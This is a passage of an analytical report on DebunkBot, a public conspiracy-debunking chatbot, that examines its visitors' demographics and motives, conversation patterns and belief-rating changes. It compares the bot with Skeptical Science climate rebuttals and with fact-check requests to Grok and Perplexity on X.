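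DebunkBot has no control group whose answers could be trimmed, so this calculation is impossible. The simpler check from the trials, which assumes that everyone who left kept their original belief, is almost useless when nine-tenths of visitors are missing. If belief fell by an average of 15 points (an invented figure) among 3,000 completers, the check would give an average fall of 1.5 points across all 30,000 visitors.

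That average would understate the chatbot's effect, because many of those visitors never read any of its arguments. A better calculation would include only people who saw the first reply. Dollman's post doesn't say how many did, but the same assumption would give an average fall of 7.5 points if there were 6,000 of them, and about 11 points if there were 4,000.

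## Who comes to a debunking chatbot, and why

The typical DebunkBot user on record is a white, middle-aged Democrat with at least one university degree. Dollman calls the group "preposterously educated". The most common qualification was a bachelor's degree, followed closely by a master's, and more users had a doctorate than had only a high-school diploma. Their average age was 48, and 89% were white. About 68% were Democrats or leaned Democratic, 11.5% were Republicans of any kind, and 20.6% called themselves strictly independent.

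The paid participants in the 2024 trial were a little younger, with average ages of 45.7 and 41.9 in the two experiments, as Costello and colleagues originally reported. Census quotas made them more racially mixed. They leaned only slightly liberal, averaging 3.04 and 3.09 on a scale from 1 (liberal) to 6 (conservative). The website's users, with six Democrats for every Republican, clearly had a stronger lean, though an exact comparison isn't possible because the trial measured ideology and the website asked about party.

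The website figures cover only people who finished, shared their data and filled in the optional page at the end. About a third of completers withheld their data. If all of them were Republicans and everyone else filled in the page, Republicans would make up about 42% of completers and Democrats about 45%. That assumption is extreme, so Democrats very probably outnumbered Republicans among those who finished, but the true ratio could be well below six to one.

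### What the publicity explains

Much of the lean probably comes from where people heard about the site. The New York Times article brought in much of the early traffic, and Pew Research Center (2025) found that Democrats are much more likely than Republicans to use and trust that newspaper. The same is true of NBC, whose evening news programme interviewed Costello. American University also lists The LA Times, The Guardian and BBC World News among the outlets that covered the bot.

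Readership alone could produce DebunkBot's ratio of six Democrats to one Republican. According to Pew Research Center, 10% of Democrats regularly get news from The Atlantic, compared with 1% of Republicans. For Politico, the figures are 12% and 4%. If the two parties were the same size and their readers were equally likely to follow a link, a story in The Atlantic would bring in ten Democrats for every Republican, and a story in Politico would bring in three.

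But a less lopsided readership would give the same result if Republican readers were also less interested in the bot or more likely to give up on it. Dollman doesn't break visitors down by referring site, which would help separate these explanations. The Wall Street Journal would be a good test case because its interview with Rand gave the chatbot's address, and its readership is more evenly split, with 16% of Democrats and 12% of Republicans reading it. If visitors from that interview were still overwhelmingly Democratic, the chatbot's site itself would be putting Republicans off.

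The site's presentation may affect who uses it. Dollman reports Costello's suggestion that an "EagleChat" version with different branding could appeal more to "a certain crowd". The site also resembles a university survey, which the Tech & Learning reviewer, who teaches at a university, found "a little cumbersome". People who write for a living or spent years in higher education may mind this less, which could explain some of the doctorates among its users.

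Some of the visitors were probably not American, given the coverage in Britain and Germany, but Dollman doesn't report their countries. Some non-American visitors may have answered "independent" to a question about American parties because no other answer fit better.

### The theories they named

Visitors most often named theories about 9/11 (2,910 mentions), the Kennedy assassination (2,621), COVID-19 (2,277) and the moon landing (2,062). UFOs, the 2020 election and the flat Earth came next, with 1,000 to 1,400 mentions each.

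A list of the theories visitors mention is good evidence of which theories come to mind when a website asks for one, but weaker evidence of what visitors believe. A DW journalist who posed as a moon-landing doubter chose that theory after looking over the ones trial participants had held, because it was less politically fraught than most. In the list, the journalist's entry looks the same as one from someone who sincerely doubts the landings.

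People often name the Kennedy assassination partly because many really do suspect a plot. Theories about Kennedy's death were also the largest group among the believers in the paid trial, at roughly 15% of the total, so naming a familiar theory isn't a sign that someone is pretending to believe it.

Visitors mentioned the flat Earth more than 1,000 times, but a good number of them seem not to have been serious, given how many of the site's known users have doctorates. Some also entered the theory that birds aren't real, which began as a joke. However, the education figures cover only people who stayed to the end, while the list could include anyone who wrote an entry. A sincere flat-Earther could have typed in the theory, disliked the first reply and left.

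The labels also group together very different claims. "COVID-19" could mean that the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, which Dollman entered when trying the bot. It could also mean that Bill Gates put 5G chips in the vaccine, which the host of Pioneers of AI said her mother had half believed. The 665 mentions of the attempt to kill Donald Trump are also ambiguous. Rand told the podcast that people on the right suspected the Secret Service of letting the gunman through, while people on the left thought it was a publicity stunt. A mostly Democratic audience may therefore have brought some sincere conspiracy beliefs of its own.

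Dollman gives belief ratings only for all theories combined, so we can't tell how many of the people who entered a particular theory said at the start that they believed it. About 6% of respondents rated their theory at 0 both before and after the conversation, and Dollman reasonably concludes that they never believed it. The real share of non-believers must be higher, because someone pretending to believe a theory will choose a number like the DW journalist's 70.

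### Reasons for coming

Nobody has published a measurement of why people visit DebunkBot. Dollman planned to sort users into types, but that part of the post is still marked as forthcoming, and Dollman doesn't report what people wrote on the optional comments page. The remaining evidence, from reviews, interviews and advice to possible users, can show that some people come for a certain reason, but not how many.

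Curiosity is the easiest motive to document. Visits rose and fell with news coverage, and most people left without finishing. Rosenbluth (2024) reported in the New York Times that many people had "doubted or abandoned false beliefs" after a short conversation with the bot, and it is natural to want to see how a machine does that. Curious visitors may not have a theory of their own to discuss. The host of Pioneers of AI tried some COVID theories on the site and told Rand she felt she had to be a believer for it to really work.

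Other visitors want to beat the bot, and the landing page more or less invites them to try. The DW journalist wrote of having "three shots to try and outsmart this thing", and used one on the reflectors that astronauts left on the Moon and another on a 1976 book that helped to start the theory. Other people probably visit for the same reason. Their visits would be counterexamples, as the journalist's is, to what Costello told American University: that "the only reason" to talk to a bot is to find out what is true, since there is no other person to argue with. Firm believers may also want to beat the bot, so a visitor who does isn't necessarily pretending to believe.

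Some people pose as believers, usually to review the bot. The best-informed were probably Brent Lee and Neil Sanders, two former conspiracy believers who host a podcast about such theories. In Some Dare Call It Conspiracy's *Can AI Reduce Conspiracy Beliefs?*, they argued as they would have when they still believed. They raised the supposed demolition of the Twin Towers, the air-defence exercises under way on the day of the attacks, and the lack of security footage from the Pentagon. They thought the bot's answers were factually sound but too simple for a committed believer, who might also find them patronizing. Their history makes this view worth taking seriously, although people who have changed their minds may misjudge what would have persuaded them earlier.

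Some teachers already use the chatbot in lessons. The Tech & Learning reviewer, who tried it on Pearl Harbor and the supposed UFO crash at Roswell, planned to do the same. The reviewer wanted students to examine the AI as well as the theories, by asking what bias its answers showed and what they left out. The reviewer was unsure about recommending it to an actual believer, having found that most believers fix on one strange fact and dismiss everything else. The minimum age of 18 should limit classroom use to colleges and adult education, but a class could still add dozens of conversations in an hour, most of them about theories the students don't believe.

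### People who come on someone else's behalf

Much of the publicity addressed people who know someone who believes a conspiracy theory. Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024) opened with an uncle who believes 9/11 never happened and a neighbour who thinks Joe Biden stole the 2020 election. It told readers they probably didn't want to argue with these people, and asked what would happen if a chatbot could do it for them. BoingBoing (2024) ran an appeal to pass the link to "conspiratorial friends and family members" and have it ready at Thanksgiving.

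Rand recommends rehearsing alone as well as handing the believer a phone. On Pioneers of AI, Rand suggested typing what a friend or relative says into the chatbot, reading the replies, and arriving at the Thanksgiving table with "that ammunition ready".

Helpers have good reason to want support. Rand argued on the podcast that hardly anyone likes to contradict a relative at dinner, so most people change the subject, and the believer takes their silence for agreement. In separate research, Rand and Pennycook found that believers greatly overestimate how many others share their theory, and this silence may be one reason. A chatbot can handle the parts of the argument that need detailed knowledge, but the helper still has to raise the subject. The podcast's host said she would send her mother the link, then joked that her mother would hate her if she heard the episode.

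How a helper offers the bot probably matters. Rand told The Wall Street Journal about unpublished experiments in which a condescending "expert" persuaded people as well as a polite one did, but left them less interested in talking. Being handed a program called DebunkBot could easily feel condescending, even if its replies are polite.

The two approaches also produce very different data. A helper who rehearses alone enters another person's theory and reasons, and any rating they give is guessed or role-played. When a believer takes the phone, the rating may be real, but a relative may be watching the screen, and the age and party given at the end could be either person's. None of these sources indicates how many people followed the advice.

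### Doubters and trolls

The bot could most directly help people in real doubt, but they are also the users about whom there is the least public evidence. The clearest example is a participant in the paid trial, who told the chatbot that this was "the very first time I have gotten a response that made real, logical, sense" about the Illuminati, a secret society that features in many conspiracy theories. Some visitors to the website presumably feel the same way. Costello thinks the bot appeals to people partly because it doesn't judge them, and a person who is embarrassed by a doubt may well prefer to raise it with a machine. The lack of published accounts doesn't mean that doubters are rare, because they have less reason to write about their visits than journalists and podcasters do.

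Trolls, who enter nonsense or abuse for fun, are easier to spot. Dollman had to remove absurd ages before calculating the average, and suspects that the landing page encourages trolling. The planned typology would sort visitors into four groups: those who make no effort, pure trolls, the purely hostile, and those who engage genuinely. Dollman would trust belief ratings only from the last group.

Conversations alone may not be enough to sort people this way, because a hostile believer and a troll can write the same insult, and someone who pretends well looks like a genuine participant. Knowing something about visitors before they start would help.

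### What one question at the start would settle

The site could ask visitors why they came, just before they describe a theory. The answers offered might be that they believe a theory and want to hear the other side, are unsure about one, are curious about the bot, want to see if they can beat it, are preparing to talk to someone else, or are trying it for teaching or work. The question would need to allow more than one answer, since someone who believes a theory can also be curious about the bot and want to beat it.

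This would give the first estimate of how common each motive is. It would also let researchers set aside the ratings of people who say they are playing a role, instead of averaging them with believers' ratings.

The biggest gain would be learning who leaves before finishing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 visitors answer the question and 200 say they believe their theory. If 100 people finish and only 10 of those are believers, then 5% of believers finished, compared with about 11% of everyone else. Researchers would then know that the results mostly describe people who didn't believe their theory to begin with. With the present design, they would see only the 100 who finished.

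Trolls would still lie, and a few believers would still call themselves curious rather than admit to a belief. An extra question might also drive some people away, even though it takes only seconds to answer. To limit this, the site could ask only a random half of its visitors and check whether they leave more often than the other half.

### Does the site reach the people who need it least?

Imhoff, the psychologist who doubted in 2024 that many believers would face a chatbot, called the trial's effect one of the largest he had ever seen in a paper, but he questioned whether it solved a social problem. The website's figures give more reason to ask this. Dollman describes its users as "precisely the population least associated with conspiratorial ideation", and the DW journalist conceded that society gains little when a reporter tests a chatbot meant for someone else. Two years later, New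 Atlas reported that the researchers still saw the challenge as getting people to engage willingly.

Educated Democrats can believe conspiracy theories too, however. Costello and colleagues cite past estimates that as many as half of Americans believe at least one. Even if the rate among DebunkBot's users is much lower, some will sincerely hold beliefs that the bot could correct.

Users who don't believe a conspiracy theory could still pass the chatbot's arguments on to people who do. Some evidence suggests that the arguments would still work coming from a person, because the chatbot persuaded people just as well when researchers introduced it as a human expert. In the 2024 trial, participants who had the debunking dialogue also became more willing to ignore or argue against people who held the theory they had just discussed. But that measure combines two responses, and only arguing with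 believers might spread the correction. The measure also covers only what people intended to do, and nobody has followed public users to see whether they talked to anyone.

A helper who rehearses alone with the bot has to enter a believing relative's reasons from memory, and may state them more weakly than the relative would. The bot may then give a good answer to an argument the relative never made. Handing the relative the phone avoids this problem, if they agree to take it.

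The other reply to Imhoff's objection is that a small share of a large audience can still be a lot of people. Rand counts more than 100,000 visitors. If a tenth of them finished the debunking dialogue, as in the first four months, and one in twenty of those sincerely believed their theory, about 500 believers would have completed it. That is worthwhile for a free website that its makers barely promoted, but it is only about a quarter as many people as were in the 2024 trial, and a tiny fraction of the tens of millions of Americans who believe a conspiracy theory.

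## What visitors do in the conversation, and how far their beliefs move

Most of DebunkBot's messages are longer than 400 words, while most visitors' messages are under 50, according to Dollman. A visitor who finishes the conversation typically reads well over 1,000 words of argument and writes fewer than 200. At the end, 61% of users rate their belief lower than they did at the start, but the site has no control group, so it is unclear how many would have done so anyway.

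### Long messages, short replies

The messages in the paid trials were equally long. In Study 1 of *Just the Facts*, the AI wrote an average of 1,226 words over three messages in the standard debunking dialogue, or about 409 words per message. Costello and colleagues had another model pick out the factual claims in these conversations, and it found about 26 in each. Hardly anyone will answer that many claims in a chat box, but a visitor can dispute one or two, or reply to the whole message with a single word.

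Many visitors send very short messages. The shortest that Dollman describes simply agree ("ok", "sure") or disagree without giving a reason ("im not convinced"). Many of the very short messages in the last turn are a "bye" or "thank you".

Visitors' messages are much shorter in the last turn than in the first, which Dollman describes as a big drop in engagement. Some of the drop in length probably comes from the site's design. Visitors can send only three replies, so the first of their four messages must be the reasons they typed before the chat opened, when the site asked them to share more about their theory. Even an interested person would probably write less in a chat reply than in response to that request.

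Paid participants don't write much either. In the four experiments of *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, they wrote about 120 words per conversation, although they could send up to ten messages. The AI wrote between 820 and 2,580 words, depending on the model. So short messages on the website don't suggest that its visitors are unusually bored or insincere.

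Dollman expected people on phones to write much less than people at a desktop computer, but the difference was small. Desktop messages were about 7 words longer at the median, 4 at the 25th percentile and 15 at the 75th. This comparison is useful because the paid experiments turned away many phone users. Phones could still affect who stays, since people who dislike typing on them may have left before sending anything.

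### A friendly and rather evasive bot

Dollman tested the bot with the theory that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. Its first three messages each opened with praise, first for Dollman's willingness to explore other perspectives, then for the "important points" Dollman had raised, and then for Dollman's candor. Dollman compares the tone to customer service and suspects, without much confidence, that the people misinformation experts most want to reach would find it patronizing.

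This kind of praise also appears in the 2024 trial. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, report that the trial's chatbot often used techniques from motivational interviewing, a counselling method that relies on open questions, affirmation and reflecting back what the person has said. The researchers had not prompted it to use these techniques.

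Friendliness seems to contribute little to persuasion. In *Just the Facts*, the model built much less rapport when the researchers told it to inform rather than persuade, yet belief fell by about as much. Across the conversations in four of the Study 1 conditions, rapport was almost unrelated to the change in belief, while belief tended to fall more when the model gave more evidence and cited more sources. The site could probably cut most of the praise without making the bot less persuasive. The experiments can't show whether this would keep more visitors in the conversation, because their participants were paid to stay.

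Dollman also found the bot evasive when pressed for details. Its best answer came late in the conversation, when Dollman asked for the single piece of evidence most damaging to the lab-leak theory. Until then it had mostly responded to whatever Dollman raised. Dollman would like the bot to take more initiative. This would especially help visitors who only type "ok", since they are unlikely to ask for its best evidence.

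### Why it argued against a reasonable belief

The bot responded poorly to Dollman's view of ketogenic diets because it is instructed to argue against whatever the user has entered. It isn't instructed to consider whether the belief is plausible or whether the user's confidence is about right. Dollman was only 55% confident, but the bot responded as it might to someone who was 95% sure that smoking doesn't cause lung cancer.

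Dollman proposes a "CalibrationBot", which would try to match the user's confidence to the evidence. It would argue hard with the smoker and might largely agree with the dieter. The site's program already estimates how plausible each belief is, but as far as Dollman can tell, it uses the estimate only for the feedback at the end. Passing the estimate to the model would be fairly easy, but making sure it is right would be harder, and on a disputed question the bot would push everyone towards whatever number the model had produced. People's own ratings are also rough, and Dollman later thought that 40% would have been a better rating than 55%.

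Results from the 2024 trial suggest that a chatbot with one-sided instructions has less effect on plausible beliefs. In the trial's second experiment, Costello and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo rate the plausibility of each participant's theory. By the original figures, which predate the 2026 correction, the dialogue lowered belief by 16.3 points for the least plausible theories and by 5.5 points for those one step below the most plausible, though chance could explain the smaller drop.

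About 1.2% of participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments. The dialogue raised their belief by an estimated 6.5 points, but the group was so small that the true effect could have been a large rise or a large fall. The effect on them still differed from the effect on everyone else by more than chance would explain.

A professional fact-checker also examined 128 claims from a sample of the trial's conversations and rated 127 true and one misleading. But a chatbot can mislead with accurate facts by choosing only those that support one side, and a bot with these instructions is likely to do that. Such one-sidedness probably matters more on the website than in the trial, because about a third of the people on the website's conspiracy route had not described a conspiracy theory.

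### How paid participants resisted

A reply like "im not convinced" doesn't explain why. Transcripts from the paid trial are more informative because some participants explained at length why they rejected the bot's arguments. Wardle and colleagues describe their own analysis of these transcripts, with Brown as lead author. They combined statistical modelling with a close reading of what people wrote, and found that resistance was central among the participants most invested in their theory.

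Some unpersuaded participants said only that they hadn't changed their minds. Others thought the bot was naive. One complained that it interpreted everything "as sunshine and rainbows", and another said it accepted anything in writing as true. Some argued that liberals program all AI chatbots. A few were angry, including one who was sick of talking to "a pile of wires and electrical impulses".

Wardle and colleagues call the complaints about naivety and bias "negative anthropomorphism", meaning that people attribute human failings to a machine and then dismiss its arguments because of them. This could limit how much extra evidence helps, because a person who thinks the bot believes whatever officials write will not be impressed when it cites another official report.

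When Costello and colleagues asked participants directly in Study 1 of *Just the Facts*, people whose ratings had not fallen complained that the AI offered too little depth or evidence, and that it was biased or untrustworthy. People whose ratings had fallen mostly credited its facts and logic. But 11% of the first group said something good about the AI, and 15% of the second included a criticism. A visitor's thanks or complaint on the website is therefore weak evidence of whether they changed their mind.

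Open hostility may be rarer in completed website conversations than in the trial, because annoyed visitors can leave. The site's trolls will partly offset this, and their insults may have little to do with what the bot wrote.

Wardle and colleagues worry that a bad conversation could strengthen a resistant person's belief or put them off AI in general. The 2024 trial's researchers have some evidence on the second risk from a supplementary study of 101 believers recruited through Lucid, another survey supplier. Trust in AI rose by an average of 0.8 points after the debunking dialogue. Costello and colleagues' *Just the Facts* describes the same question as having a seven-point scale, so this was a fairly large rise. But the study had no control group, and a minority could have come away trusting AI less even though the average rose.

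### Ratings before and after

Among the public users in Dollman's analysis, 61% were less certain of their theory after the conversation, 23% gave the same rating, and 17% were more certain (percentages are rounded). Individual changes ranged from a fall of 100 points to a rise of 100. Many ratings clustered between 50 and 100 before the conversation, and this cluster was flatter afterward.

Ratings also spread out in the paid trials. In the standard dialogue of *Just the Facts* Study 1, the standard deviation of ratings, a measure of their spread, rose from 15.6 to 24.6 points. This happens when some people move a long way and others hardly move. The increase is partly due to the trial's rules, which required a first rating of 50 or more but didn't restrict the second.

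The 61% includes everyone whose rating fell, even by one point. Dollman doubts that most people can express their confidence that precisely, so Dollman also sorted the ratings into seven bands, from "definitely false" (0 to 15) to "definitely true" (85 to 100). A drop from 93 to 90 then no longer counts as a change, although a drop from 86 to 84 still does.

Most of the 23% of users whose ratings didn't change had chosen 0, 50 or 100. Of all users, 9% stayed at 100, 6% at 0, and 3% at 50. Only about 5% gave the same rating twice anywhere else on the scale. It is hard to return a slider to exactly 73 from memory, so some of the small rises and falls will reflect this difficulty rather than a change in belief.

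Dollman suspects that people who answer 100 twice are either trolling or don't understand what complete certainty means. A simpler explanation is that many of them use 100 to mean "very sure". Many participants in the 2024 trial also expressed maximal confidence, and such people can be persuaded. In the Lucid study, belief fell by about 12 points among the 57 people who had started at 90 or above. Some website users who stayed at 100 may have entered something true. Dollman would like the site to detect when someone answers 100 twice and ask for an explanation. *Just the Facts* asked people why they hadn't found the AI persuasive, and the same question would work here.

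The people who answered 0 twice had no belief to lose. Without them, the share who became less certain is

61 ÷ (100 − 6) = 0.649, or about 65%.

The shares with unchanged and higher ratings are then both about 18%.

This correction is incomplete because it removes only the non-believers who stayed at 0. Anyone who started at 0 and moved the slider up still counts as having become more certain. Removing everyone who started at 0 would be cleaner and could only raise the 65%.

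### What could move a rating besides the arguments

The slider starts at 50, so some of the visitors who answered 50 both times may have clicked through without moving it. Dollman also suggests that people choose 50 whenever they are unsure, even if they lean one way.

Clicking through only the second question would distort the results more. A visitor who enters 80 at the start and skips the final slider, leaving it at 50, will seem to have dropped 30 points, while one who started at 20 will seem to have risen by 30. If more visitors start above 50 than below it, these skips will create more false drops than false rises.

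Nobody knows how often this happens on the site, but inattention can be very common in online surveys. In the Lucid study, only 211 of the 901 people who entered passed the attention checks and began the conversation. Researchers could gauge the problem by leaving out everyone whose second rating is exactly 50 and seeing how much the shares change. A slider with no marker until the visitor clicks it would prevent the problem.

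People who pretend to believe a theory can affect the results even more. Suppose someone posing as a moon-landing denier rates their belief at 90, argues for three rounds, then drops the act and answers 0. The data show a fall of 90 points, although the person's belief never changed. Someone who stays in character to beat the bot might instead finish at 100. Insincere users could therefore make the chatbot look more or less persuasive than it is, depending on whether they keep up the act.

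Regression to the mean, the drift of extreme first ratings towards milder ones, can also move ratings in both directions. The paid trials included only people who started at 50 or above, whose ratings could mainly drift down, and the control groups' ratings fell only slightly. The website also accepts low first ratings, which tend to drift up, and this may explain some of the 17% who became more certain. The control groups' small average change is not a reliable guide to drift on the website, which has no attention checks and may have more people answering carelessly.

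The ends of the scale cause a related problem. Someone who starts at 100 cannot rise, so even random changes among these users would all count towards the 61%.

The 61% also leaves out everyone who quit during the conversation. If as many people had quit as finished, and none of those who quit had become less certain, the share who became less certain would be about 30%. If those who quit had become less certain as often as those who finished, it would still be 61%.

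Even a sincere and careful second rating shows only what a visitor thinks a few minutes after the conversation. A visitor may lower the rating partly to be polite, or may be impressed at first but soon return to the old view. In the 2024 trial the change lasted for two months, but the website has no follow-up and asks visitors not to give identifying details. It could offer a link for returning later, though few people would probably use it. Nearly a third of the participants in the trial's first experiment missed the two-month survey.

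### Public users beside paid participants

For the 2024 trial, Costello and colleagues reported average changes and the share of participants who crossed the midpoint, but not the shares whose ratings fell, stayed the same or rose. The closest available comparison is in *Just the Facts*, which analyzed the explanations 1,058 participants gave in response to a question about persuasion. Of these participants, 584 had lowered their rating and 474 had not. They came from seven versions of the debunking dialogue, all of which allowed the AI to use evidence.

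| Second rating compared with the first | Public users (Dollman) | Public users without the 0-to-0 group | Paid participants (Costello and colleagues) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lower | 61% | 65% | 55% |
| The same | 23% | 18% | 45% (same or higher) |
| Higher | 17% | 18% | |

The paid figure leaves out 103 eligible participants who had no usable explanation. The share would be 59% if all of them had lowered their ratings and 50% if none had. Public users therefore lowered their ratings at least as often as these paid participants. This is a little surprising, because everyone in the paid group started at 50 or above, while some public users started at or near 0 and had little or no room to go lower.

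These results don't show that the chatbot works better on people who seek it out. Nearly all the paid participants finished, while the public figures cover only the small share of visitors who finished and had not opted out of data sharing at the start. Unconvinced visitors may have left first. Some of the falls in belief recorded on the website may also have come from visitors who answered carelessly the second time or stopped pretending to hold a belief. The paid experiments, which used attention checks, mostly avoided this.

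The shares also don't show the size of the average change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scores of 61 of 100 users fell by 2 points each and those of 17 rose by 5. The average fall would be about 0.4 points. If the same 61 scores had instead fallen by 30 points each, the three percentages would be the same, but the average fall would be about 17 points.

The imbalance between falls and rises in belief is more informative. Between three and four public users became less certain for every one who became more certain. If people had just been imprecise with the slider, the two numbers would have been much closer, except among those who started near either end. The same kind of dialogue lowered belief in every randomized trial with paid participants, so the chatbot very probably caused some of the change on the website too. But these percentages could come from an effect as large as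 in the trials, or from a modest effect combined with careless answers and selective quitting.

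## Other public tools that people seek out to check or change beliefs

DebunkBot is one website, and much of its early traffic came from a burst of news coverage, so some of what Dollman found may be specific to it. Researchers have also studied people who looked up rebuttals of climate myths, asked an AI on the social network X whether a post was true, or played a game about fake news. People use all of these tools by choice, though none of them runs a debunking dialogue. The game offers the clearest comparison with paid samples, because researchers tested it first on people who had sought it out and then in a randomized trial.

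### Climate rebuttals found through Google

Skeptical Science is a non-profit website that academics and volunteers run to correct misinformation about climate change. John Cook founded it in 2007. It now has more than 250 rebuttals, each answering one claim, such as that the world is cooling. The most popular get more than 20,000 views a month.

Cook, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the impact of Skeptical Science rebuttals in reducing climate misperceptions*, surveyed people who reached a rebuttal from a Google search between November 2021 and July 2025. A pop-up invited them to take part. Those who agreed saw one randomly chosen statement, either a climate fact or a myth relevant to the page, and rated their agreement with it on a six-point scale. Those who then scrolled to the end of the rebuttal rated the same statement again.

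Of the 858,016 visitors shown the survey invitation, 13,432 (1.6%) gave a first rating and 6,261 gave both ratings. Those 6,261 are 47% of the visitors who started but less than 1% of those invited. Most of the rest declined only the survey, and many probably read the rebuttal page anyway. On DebunkBot, by contrast, visitors must give a second rating to finish the process.

Before reading anything, 66.5% of participants already agreed with the climate science, and 46.3% gave the most accurate answer. Most of the others firmly disagreed, and relatively few were undecided. Like DebunkBot, the site drew many people who didn't hold the belief it argues against. These visitors came from a search engine, so news coverage can't be the only reason that debunking tools attract such people. But the true share of visitors who already agreed could be lower than two-thirds, because people who like the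 site may be more willing to answer its survey.

It isn't clear why people who accept climate science look up rebuttals. In the preprint *Quantifying the Impact of Skeptical Science Rebuttals in Reducing Climate Misperceptions* (2025), Cook's team inferred that many came to the Skeptical Science site to gather answers to use on others. A referee objected that the survey had not asked about this, and that these visitors might have been doing their own research or just been interested. Another referee asked what people had typed into Google. In the final paper, the team keeps the idea as one possible interpretation and says they have no data to support it. The team will probably ask future participants why they came to the site, according to Skeptical Science's conference presentation *EGU2026* (2026).

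After reading a rebuttal, participants agreed less with both the myths and the facts. Cook and colleagues conclude that the site improved discernment, the ability to tell facts from myths, because agreement with the myths fell further. This conclusion is weak because, when they combined the two groups, the overall gain in accuracy was small and chance could easily explain it (p = 0.49).

The site had no comparison group, so the rebuttals may not have caused all of these changes. Nearly half of the participants started at the most accurate answer and could only become less accurate. Random changes in their answers could therefore explain why agreement with the facts fell, but they would have raised agreement with the myths, which also fell. Agreement with both would fall if people are less inclined to agree with a statement the second time they see it, or if the rebuttals left readers more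 doubtful about everything.

The participants with the least accurate views improved the most, which Cook and colleagues call encouraging, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern. The correlation between the first rating and the change was also weak, at −0.1. Of those who started on the inaccurate side, 7.2% ended on the accurate side. If a third of the 6,261 participants started on the inaccurate side, about 150 people crossed over in almost four years. Cook and colleagues don't report how many crossed in the other direction, so this number may overstate the net gain.

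Cook and colleagues found that the three rebuttals with the best results clearly explained a replacement fact, which accounts for the evidence at least as well as the myth does, while the three with the worst results did not. Two of the worst three were versions of a page about the claim that carbon dioxide levels were much higher in the distant past, and neither explained that the Sun was cooler then. Including a replacement fact is sensible advice for anyone writing rebuttals, but the evidence for it is weak. Some of the 20 ranked rebuttals had little more than 50 participants, so chance will have affected the order, and the explanation comes from the team's own reading of six pages.

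Half of the participants spent a minute or less between the two ratings. One referee suggested excluding the fastest readers, but the team kept them because people skim websites in practice. That makes sense for measuring the site's effect on its visitors, but is less helpful for finding out whether the rebuttals persuade people who read them properly. No earlier research had tested the rebuttals, so there is no randomized trial to compare with these results.

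### The DebunkBot team's climate and vaccine chatbots

The public tools most similar to DebunkBot are the chatbots on climate change and the HPV vaccine. Rand and colleagues link each one to a working paper and let readers browse conversations from the climate project. Their list doesn't include visitor numbers, completion rates or belief ratings for either site.

Such data would be useful because the two bots have different branding. The climate bot is part of the DebunkBot website, while the HPV bot has its own web address, made from the words "health info bot". If the HPV bot attracted a more politically mixed group, this would fit Costello's suggestion that branding affects who comes, but it would not prove it, because parents worried about a vaccine differ in many ways from people interested in climate change. A better test would put the same chatbot online under two names.

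The climate paper's title includes "inaction" as well as skepticism. A bot that also addresses inaction could be useful to people who already accept the science, like most of the Skeptical Science participants. Their belief ratings would change little even if the conversation led them to act.

### Asking an AI whether a post is true

Many more people ask for fact-checks on X. A user can tag Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, under someone's post, and it replies in public. Perplexity, an AI search tool, has an account that works the same way. The news site Indicator reports that "@grok is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on the platform.

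Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests to the two bots between February and September 2025 in *@Grok Is This True?*. Other versions of the paper give lower totals, down to about 1.4 million. Even the lowest is far above the roughly 100,000 visitors that Rand reported for DebunkBot, although one person can make many requests. Convenience probably explains much of the difference. Someone on X can ask a three-word question without leaving the post that prompted it, which is far less work than starting a conversation on DebunkBot.

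The two bots are closer to general assistants than to persuasion chatbots, because they judge whether a post is true instead of always arguing against it. The records show a lot about what people want to check, but they can't show whether people change their minds, because nobody asks users to rate their belief before or after the answer.

#### Who asks, and about whose posts

Renault and colleagues found that people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true for Perplexity. Both bots answer on X, so the mix of people on the platform can't explain both results. People seem to choose a bot partly by the political side they associate it with, or to hear about it from people who share their politics.

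This differs from DebunkBot, whose known users included six Democrats for every Republican. Republicans do ask AI systems to check claims when the tool is readily available and they don't see it as belonging to the other side. But asking about someone else's post is easier than submitting one's own belief for correction, so the Grok requests don't show that Republicans would be equally willing to have a debunking dialogue.

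Users from both parties were more likely to request checks on posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Democrats therefore mostly checked the other party's posts. Republicans mostly checked their own party's posts, perhaps because they see more of them, so their requests may not reflect unusual self-criticism.

The choice of bot can affect the answer. Grok and Perplexity gave matching ratings 52.6% of the time, and on 13.6% of posts one rated the claim true and the other false. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. In a later version of the study, which used 188 posts, these figures were closer, at 57.9% and 59.3%. Many of these posts were evidently hard even for professionals to classify.

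#### What people want from the answer

In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) analyzed 169,137 exchanges with Grok in many languages from its first three months on X. Another AI model sorted them by purpose. About 18% were requests to verify something, 37% asked for other information, 12.5% were part of a debate, and 10% were jokes. Renault and colleagues found that fact-checks made up only 7.6% of all interactions, but they covered a longer period, two bots and English-language requests, and the two teams may have defined fact-checks differently.

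According to Bobek and colleagues, 76.8% of users asked Grok only once. That probably overstates how many people never returned, because the team worked from a sample, and someone who asked ten questions could easily appear in it only once. The people who appeared more than once were more likely to be using Grok in a debate (18.6%, against 10.3% of one-time users) and less likely to be verifying a claim (15%, against 20.2%). Regular users may therefore want support for an argument more than they want to learn whether something is true, much like the helpers who consult DebunkBot before a family dinner.

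These motives are hard to tell apart from the wording alone, since "is this true?" can express doubt, hope or mockery. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 such requests from January and February 2026. They used an AI model to judge sincerity, and it classified 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no question. Renault and colleagues had set aside only about 5% of answers as humorous. The studies measured slightly different things, but the gap suggests that Dollman's plan to sort DebunkBot users by reading their conversations would also depend heavily on how the categories are defined.

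#### About half of the questioned posts were true

Wack and Warren found that Grok judged 51.4% of the posts true when it gave a clear verdict, and 53.2% when they kept only the sincere requests. As a check, they had Perplexity judge a sample of the same posts, and it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. The two models could share some errors, but it is unlikely that nearly all the questioned posts were false.

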